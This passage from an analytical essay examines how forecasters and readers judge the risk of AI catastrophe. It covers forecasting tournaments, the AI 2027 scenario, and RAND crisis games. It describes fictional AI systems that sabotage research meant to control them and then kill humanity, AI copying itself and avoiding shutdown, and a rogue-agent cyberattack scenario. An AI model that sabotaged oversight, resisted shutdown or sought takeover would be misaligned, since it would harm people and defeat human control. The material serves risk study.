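Ashkinaze and colleagues write that complaints of implausibility were more common for satellites, at 37.2 per cent of substantive negative comments against 21.8 per cent for science funding. But participants made only 78 substantive negative comments about the satellite task and 133 about the science one, so both percentages come to 29 people. In each experiment, a little under a tenth of the writers said the story was implausible. Average views on satellite policy still moved, although the comments don't show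 whether the doubters' views did.

The As-If Machine experiments could not have shown people overreacting. The researchers did not ask participants how likely a satellite attack was, so those who did the writing may have come to feel closer to it without thinking it any more probable, or they may have greatly overestimated its likelihood. There is also no correct amount for a country to spend on protecting satellites. It is somewhat reassuring that the gains in closeness came mostly from people who would otherwise have felt that the issue had little to do with them. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the program could make a manufactured risk feel just as personal as a real one. They measured the effects straight after the writing, and both futures were bad.

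An experiment on climate change came closer to testing overreaction, because everyone in it received the same facts. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents two versions of the year 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some parents read a plain report, and others read the same content in an AI-written letter from a stranger in 2050 or from their own child as an adult. The letters raised concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations, even when they came from the reader's own child. Many people have already made up their minds about climate policy, as they have about science funding.

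Powdthavee and colleagues also asked how likely each future was, and people who read a letter thought the good outcome less likely than people who read the report. The facts were the same, so the form changed people's estimates, though this doesn't show which estimates were more accurate. The groups may also have differed in who remained. The analysis kept only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures: 659 who read the report, 515 who read the stranger's letter and 480 who read the child's. If the groups started equal in size, many more people gave up on the letters than on the report, and those who continued may have been more pessimistic to begin with.

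## Forecasters who disagree about AI catastrophe

Newcomers to AI risk raised their estimates in one evening at the Harvard talk. Skilled forecasters hardly changed theirs after arguing with AI specialists for four months in 2022, and neither did a smaller group after eight weeks in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran both projects. They help test whether very low estimates come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, because by the end of the second project the sceptics could write out the case for AI catastrophe themselves.

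### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered 172 forecasting questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts on one of these threats. Others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly about events no more than two years ahead. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages, with incentives to forecast well and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

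The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but the gap was by far the widest for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much.

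*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that the experts are more likely to be wrong. Superforecasters who are generally too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail, whereas an expert on extinction can be too pessimistic for a whole career without learning it. The third of participants most worried about AI also gave a 0.14 per cent chance to a different catastrophe that seems to have little to do with AI, compared with 0.01 per cent from the least worried third. This gap could reflect general pessimism, but someone who thinks civilisation is fragile would also reasonably rate several dangers higher. Feedback on elections and oil prices may also teach a forecaster little about events that have never happened.

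### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers blamed the tournament's format for the lack of agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never really encountered the arguments for AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while working on a dozen other questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put AI extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk and paid for the project, recommended many of them.

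The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century could be the most important in history, and most of them put questions to specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

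Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
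| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave a reason from outside the project: governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error.

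A wish to please the project's hosts doesn't explain the sceptics' low figures. The project was funded by people who worry about AI, so sceptics who wanted to please the hosts would have raised their estimates after doing the extra reading. Disagreements often persist on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, and only about 34 per cent of them reported that anyone's beliefs had changed.

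### Why they did not converge

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the worried group and the sceptics each gave an account of the other's case that closely matched the other's own. However, a few people still complained that the other side had misread them, and summarising an argument takes less understanding than seeing why others find it convincing.

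Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The effect is small partly because a forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, as it should for listeners at the Harvard talk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can therefore give at most a 10 per cent chance to news that would raise her estimate to 1 per cent.

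The two sides agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median worried participant 88 per cent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would lead to at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

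Many sceptics therefore expect serious trouble, but later and less final. One told the group, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The definition of catastrophe also explains some of the gap. When the question changed to AI killing more than 60 per cent of people within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1 per cent. The worried group's median was 32 per cent, so the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

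The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* traces much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. Sceptics observe that the world usually changes slowly and distrust arguments that run through many steps of theory, while the worried group starts from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since trusted colleagues who change their minds have probably seen new evidence, but it also makes it harder for anyone to be the first to do so.

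### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about large-scale harm from AI. The survey included scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period.

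| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert's overall estimate should fall somewhere between the two columns, depending on how likely she thinks each pace is. The figure for 2100 is five times as high under the rapid pace as under the slow one. The two sides of the 2023 collaboration differed by a factor of more than 150, so disagreement about pace alone would not explain the gap between them. Part of the fivefold difference may also come from the description itself, since a detailed account of a future can raise estimates of what follows from it.

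The estimates are at least consistent with each other, unlike those Tetlock's experts gave about Canada. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, which is higher than the 10 per cent for one caused by AI.

Superforecasters thought smaller disasters were likely. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent and the median member of the public 35. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The invented winter blackout would almost certainly count. Superforecasters who give such estimates can imagine AI going wrong, even if they think extinction is very unlikely.

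### Familiarity and concern

AI experts who know the vocabulary of AI safety tend to worry more about catastrophic risks. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion goes along with familiarity.

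The survey also covered "scalable oversight", ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Fifteen per cent of those who knew the idea well agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The same correlation would appear if people already worried about AI went on to read safety papers and learn the terms, while people who found the first paper unconvincing stopped there. A job in AI safety could also produce both the vocabulary and the worry, since it teaches the terms and comes with worried colleagues. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through one fellowship in Cambridge. Only about one in ten of the experts Field invited replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views.

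Random assignment can separate these explanations, and the survey randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts to read: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The test was weak because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and the reading took only a few minutes. The sceptics of 2023 spent much longer on the arguments and finished with an estimate of 0.12 per cent. That study wasn't a randomised trial and involved only 11 people, chosen for their scepticism, but it is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

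### Resistance or judgment?

The lowest estimate in the 2023 project began at 0.0000001 per cent, or one in a billion. A person can arrive at such a number by treating the strange as impossible, as Schelling said planners do. They can also claim to have taken it from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before.

Base rates alone don't go that low. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough method for events that have never happened in *n* trials, puts the chance of one in the next trial at

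1 / (n + 2).

For 3,000 centuries without extinction, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03 per cent a century. Someone whose estimate is one in a billion must be relying on a further argument that extinction by AI is nearly impossible, and needs to be very sure of that argument. The median sceptic's 0.12 per cent is about four times the Laplace figure, so a cautious person might reach it by starting from the record of human survival and adding something for AI.

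The record is a good starting point only if the coming century resembles earlier ones, and the worried group denies that it will. They prefer to count the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, which gives a much higher base rate. That comparison is also flawed, because people design AI systems and may be able to switch them off, while the mammals had no such control over humans. Neither set of cases is obviously the right one to use. One worried participant concluded that the choice "should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points", which is as good a reason to distrust an estimate of 99 per cent as one of one in a billion.

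Forecasters also disagree about whether catastrophe needs many things to go wrong or survival needs many things to go right. Suppose extinction takes five steps. A forecaster who gives each step a 26 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, puts the risk at 0.26⁵, or 0.12 per cent. One who gives each step 72 per cent gets about 19 per cent. Two reasonable people who differ moderately at each step can therefore reach estimates like those of the two groups, without either refusing to imagine catastrophe. The worried reply that a single chain covers only one route to disaster, and that people tend to leave out the others, as they did with the car's faults. Sceptics can answer that a coherent story makes each step seem more likely than it is.

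In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used AI models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. Optimists and pessimists about AI's threat to human existence differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what, and seldom over present facts or values. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI cannot be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. This suggests evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute. However, the analysis covers only what people said on one podcast, and the AI models had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated.

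The sceptics can argue that long theoretical arguments for unprecedented events have a poor record, and that many of the people convinced by this one chose their careers because of it. They can add that extinction is much harder to cause than a disaster. An AI system would have to become much more capable than people, acquire a reason to kill all of them, survive every attempt to correct it, and reach even the last inhabited islands, all before 2100. Each failure along the way would alarm someone, and the worried group's own revisions show how strongly governments reacted even to the release of GPT-4. The sceptics still put the chance of extinction at about one in 800, which is alarming. They reached that figure after 80 hours' work, and they can state the opposing case and say what would change their minds.

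Of the four steps to accepting a catastrophe, these people had thought of it, pictured it and estimated its probability, and several also wanted action. One said the policy response to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity should be the same as for a 25 per cent chance. Resistance to accepting a catastrophe fits the one-in-a-billion estimate much better than it fits the median sceptic. The weakest part of the median sceptic's case is the assumption that the world changes slowly, which forecasters have since been able to test on AI.

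### The record on AI progress

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four tests of AI ability.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
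| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The evidence for the experts' view of AI is probably closer to the ratio for a single question, between 2 and 4 to 1, than to the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying all four ratios. Multiplying them assumes the questions are independent, but the same advances in language models lie behind all four.

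Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts, who expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Expecting slow change worked well for carbon capture but badly for AI. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

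The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a further 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published that October. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but his own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was also too low. He expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September.

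The AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were hardly better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

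Todd had been arguing since early 2025 that AI would advance quickly, and he chose which forecasts to score, but anyone can check the numbers. He also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania similarly argues that predictions of very fast AI improvement were right, but that AI has yet to transform the world.

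### From fast progress to catastrophe

An estimate of AI catastrophe has at least two parts, the chance that people build very powerful AI by a given date and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The forecasters' errors concern the first part, which the sceptics had already put at 90 per cent by 2100. If they raised it to 100 per cent and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent.

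That calculation underestimates how far the sceptics should move, because it ignores timing. One of their arguments was that 2100 is too early for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. AI that arrives decades earlier than expected leaves governments and engineers less time to prepare and leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. The 2026 panel's experts judged rapid progress five times as dangerous as slow progress, and applying the same multiplier would raise the sceptics' estimate to 0.6 per cent. That is a serious revision, but it is still about a thirtieth of the worried group's 20 per cent. The remaining gap depends on whether powerful AI would have a reason to harm people and whether people could stop it, and mathematics test scores provide little evidence about either.

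The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so accuracy gave little reason to favor either side's view of catastrophe. With only 38 questions, a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

Superforecasters' record is a reason to trust their intuitions about AI less than their reputation suggests. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance to an event that happened within three years, and the same caution could be lowering their estimates of catastrophe.

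A better test would be whether the sceptics revise their estimates when the evidence they asked for arrives. In 2023 they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would raise their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues warned that people might interpret the same event differently. Someone who expects AI to be safe could decide that a system had resisted being turned off only in a technical sense. That would be harder for a sceptic who had written down beforehand what would count and how much it would change her estimate.

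## AI 2027, a detailed story about the near future

The two sides of the 2023 collaboration exchanged probabilities and arguments, but a sceptic can't learn from an estimate of 20 per cent who would do what, or when. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published a story that supplies those details. *AI 2027* runs from the middle of 2025 to 2030 and gives dates, computing budgets and company revenues. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone.

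Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record. Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo had published a rougher scenario in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. He got many things wrong in it, but he foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

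### The story and its two endings

An invented company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By early 2027 they can do almost all of its programming, and China steals a copy of them. By the end of the year they are far better than the best people at every mental task, which AI 2027 calls superintelligence. Staff see signs that the systems are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control, and someone leaks a memo about it to the New York Times. With China only a few months behind, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

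In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI systems design successors that share their goals, spread through companies and government, and spend two years building factories and robots. In 2030, when they no longer need people, they release a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI. This works, though nobody in the story could have been confident it would.

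The AI 2027 team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play responses to an invented crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They finished the race ending first. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a single ending might have made the team look surer of disaster than they were. They also tried to write a happier version in which researchers had much longer to make AI safe, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable.

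Lifland had several reasons for preferring a story to a list of risks. Plenty of people said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like, which is why Critch and Tsimerman kept hearing "but how?" A specific story also gives critics something to disagree with, and AI 2027 offered prizes for the best alternatives. Its dated predictions can be checked later. Lifland also expected more people to finish a story than an abstract argument, and to find the danger "more pressing or real" when reading it.

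### Who read it

Lifland had seen a one-in-ten chance that AI 2027 would get about as large a response as it did. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended the scenario. Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to it in a May 2025 interview, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of AI companies automating their whole research process by the end of 2028.

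There is little evidence that the story changed anyone's estimates or plans. The testimony shows that Kokotajlo could get a hearing, but he might have got one anyway as a former OpenAI employee. Lifland thinks many readers came to see rapid progress as more plausible and some took up work on AI safety because of the story, but this is only his impression. Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after, even with a modest survey like the one Kestin and Soares ran at Harvard. Lifland was also disappointed by the alternative scenarios people sent in, so the story did less than he had hoped to start a debate among rival forecasts.

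### Ten steps at 80 per cent

Lifland's hope that a story would make the danger feel more real is close to what critics of such stories object to. In the experiments on the conjunction fallacy, people judged an event likelier once they had a cause to go with it. But each detail a writer adds is one more thing that has to come true. Suppose a story has ten steps, a reader gives each one an 80 per cent chance, and the steps are independent. She would bet on every step, yet the chance that all ten happen is

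0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 per cent. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus dismissed AI 2027 as a work of fiction.

Lifland accepts that adding detail makes a story less likely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals that the AI systems have in the story. If that estimate is right, the full story is at most 20 per cent likely, even if everything else in it is certain.

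Choosing the most likely event at every point would not have made the story realistic. Lifland gives the example of a 3 per cent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the more likely option will write two years in which nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of that is 0.97²⁴, or 48 per cent, so at least one extraordinary event is slightly more likely than none. Lifland thinks his team should probably have included more strange events, though critics would then have objected to whichever ones it chose.

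The 11 per cent is a poor estimate of the danger, however, and some forecasters call the mistake behind it the multiple-stage fallacy. The correct rule for ten events is

P(all ten) = P(first) × P(second given first) × … × P(tenth given the first nine).

Someone who rates each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened will misjudge the chance of the whole story whenever the steps depend on one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI research is either easy to automate (75 per cent) or hard (25 per cent). Each step has a 98 per cent chance if it is easy and a 26 per cent chance if it is hard. The overall chance of each step is then 80 per cent, as before, but the chance that all ten happen is now about 0.75 × 0.98¹⁰, or 61 per cent.

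Some steps in AI 2027 make later steps more likely. Lifland argues that if AI automates all programming soon, doing so will have taken less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, so superintelligence would probably follow quickly. A step can also make later ones less likely. For example, the leaked memo might alarm governments so much that they stop the race.

The 11 per cent also covers only one route. If the story fails but there is still a 20 per cent chance of reaching the same end another way, the total is 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.2, or 29 per cent. Lifland similarly treats the biological weapon as one means among many, and calls the outcome "overdetermined" once everybody defers to AI systems that have goals of their own. This supports the last steps of the story but not the earlier ones, since the systems must first acquire such goals and people must fail to correct them.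 It also supports a loss of human power more strongly than extinction. Lifland puts the chance that such systems would kill everyone below 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take very few of their resources.

Moderate differences at each step also change the answer greatly, as in the five-step example about the two groups of forecasters.

| Chance given to each of ten steps | Chance that all ten happen |
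|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

A careful person may avoid saying 98 per cent because it sounds overconfident, and doing this for ten steps lowers the total a lot. A critic can also lower the total by dividing the same events into more steps. Ten steps at 80 per cent come to 11 per cent, but twenty come to about 1 per cent. A smooth story can also lead people to rate each step too high, and if 70 per cent would have been fair for each of the ten steps, the total is only 3 per cent. The replies to the multiplication show that 11 per cent can be far too low for a catastrophe, but they don't support any particular higher figure.

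### The timeline forecast

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. The authors added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put most of the probability on later years. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top human experts was 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. The story therefore showed events happening earlier than either man's median forecast.

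The date came partly from Kokotajlo's judgment and partly from a model that used METR's measurements of "time horizons". An AI system's time horizon is the time skilled people need for the longest programming tasks it can usually complete. The model extended this trend to the point where AI could replace a company's programmers, then estimated how long it would take to reach superintelligence from there.

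Much depends on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the last. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it, the horizon becomes infinite after

d / (1 − r)

months. With a first doubling of five months, that is 50 months if each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last, 100 months if it is 5 per cent shorter, and 500 months, more than 40 years, if it is 1 per cent shorter. (The real model measures progress by computing power and better algorithms, where this example uses months.) Lifland expects the trend to speed up because an AI system that can finish a hundred-year task has few skills left to learn for a five-hundred-year one. He set the rate mainly from such intuitions and gave only a little weight to past data. In the original model he put 45 per cent on a steady trend and 45 per cent on an accelerating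 one, partly because other people disagreed with him.

A critic who writes as titotal attacked the model at length, and Peter Johnson pointed out faults privately. Lifland agreed with some of the objections and changed the model, but he rejected titotal's view that such exercises have little value. The team had also published a graph with a curve that the model did not produce. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that time horizons were progressing at 66 per cent of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the actual model.

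The authors have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was that by late 2029 AI would be good enough at programming that a company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. Lifland's median was early 2032. Antena 3 ran a headline saying that AI would no longer destroy the world any time soon. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because AI systems had improved at programming faster than the authors expected.

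In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version of the second method, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 now, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would be enough to replace the programmers. Uplift minus 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

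All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. But he and his colleagues chose the inputs themselves, and they admit that they may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views. The dates also depend heavily on the starting figure for today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and using it without changing anything else gives about 44 months, or spring 2030.

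### Predictions against events

The early part of the scenario is specific enough to check against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what happened, and the August update extended the comparison to the middle of 2026.

| Subject | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
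| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China starts merging its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress on the numerical predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. By August they estimated 70 to 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, AI would replace programmers in mid-2027. They also think most of their descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including AI agents that struggled to win ordinary users while changing the work of programmers. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), an outside review, agrees about the agents.

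The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average. In February, the average over categories such as revenue and computing power put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but the median over individual predictions was 84 per cent. They chose the lower figure because almost half of the individual predictions were about computing power, which they think is a weaker indicator of how capable AI has become. A single speed is also an odd way to score some errors. If China never merges its AI projects, the story will be wrong on that point at any pace.

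Still, the record is good for a forecast that many people called fantasy. Most forecasters whom Todd scored underestimated the pace of progress, while AI 2027 somewhat overestimated it. Respondents to a survey by AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded, also overestimated progress on the same software test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that they expected a score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81.

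The marks cover only the part of the story that its authors considered best grounded, which runs to the end of 2026 and mostly extends existing trends. They warned that their uncertainty grows sharply after that, and that the change from AI as a research engineer to AI better than everyone at everything could happen about five times slower or faster than the story describes. The theft, the sabotage, the vote and the killing all come later, and accurate predictions about revenue in 2025 are very weak evidence for any of them.

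### Unstated assumptions

Stories about rogue AI can also depend on unstated assumptions. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential risk, found 233 entries, and closely read a final set of 81 peer-reviewed papers. Some papers assumed that AI would become conscious or self-aware. Most took it for granted that AI would become more capable, and almost none discussed what its development depends on, such as chips, electricity, investment and politics.

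Bareis and colleagues also object to the probabilities in many of the papers. Two philosophers, for instance, estimated that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. The reviewers argue that such a number looks precise and impartial, which makes its author seem an expert on the future, whereas readers can see that a scenario is open to interpretation. This is a fair warning about numbers given without reasons. But a writer who gives no number can also mislead, because readers of a vivid scenario will form their own estimate, and the writer can't be held to it.

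The review does not cover AI 2027. Its authors ran their search in September 2024 and excluded blogs and books, where much of this debate takes place. Their criticism about missing conditions fits AI 2027 badly anyway, because the scenario gives figures for world spending on AI computing ($1 trillion in 2026), the electricity it uses and China's share of the relevant computing power (12 per cent). It also includes chip smuggling and the theft of trained models.

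The best reason to write such a story out in full is that it makes assumptions easier to find. On AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan noticed that people in the story struggle to give AI the goals they want, while an AI system called Agent-4 gives its own goals to its successor almost at the first attempt. Lifland replied that Agent-4 can put at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem, and that copying existing goals may be easier than creating new ones. Filan could question this step because the story includes it. Someone who wrote only that "AI may take over" would have needed the same assumption, or something like it, but readers would not have seen it.

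But writing a long story does not reveal every assumption. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its published notes implied that they did, while some authors had assumed the opposite. The project now says the forecasts apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. That condition could change the dates a great deal, and it had stayed vague through 25 exercises, comments from a hundred people and more than a year of public criticism.

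A story can also narrow what people think governments can do. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three texts: one by an organisation that expects AI to cause extinction, one by an investor who wants AI to develop without restraint, and one by researchers concerned with present harms. They argue that each outlook treats the future of AI as largely settled, which leaves readers with few policies to choose from. Three texts are a small basis for that argument. The criticism applies only partly to AI 2027, since its outcome depends on a vote, but the choice comes late and the alternative is a pause of a few months. Its writers tried to widen the options in July 2026 with a second scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, in which the American government behaves as they hope it will.

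## Crisis games about advanced AI

The AI 2027 team used tabletop exercises to help write its scenario, and the RAND Corporation uses them to find out what governments would need if such a scenario happened. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine AI scenarios in about a year and describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The games have been good at revealing where plans are missing. They are much worse at showing whether players believe such a crisis could happen, because players have to act as if it already had.

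### An attack of unknown origin

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one game over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Between 11 and 14 people played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American President in a crisis, and the facilitator played the national security adviser. RAND told players to assume that technology and world politics were much as they are today.

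When the first turn begins, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

Players in every run discussed who the attacker might be, and the response they wanted depended on the answer.

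| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

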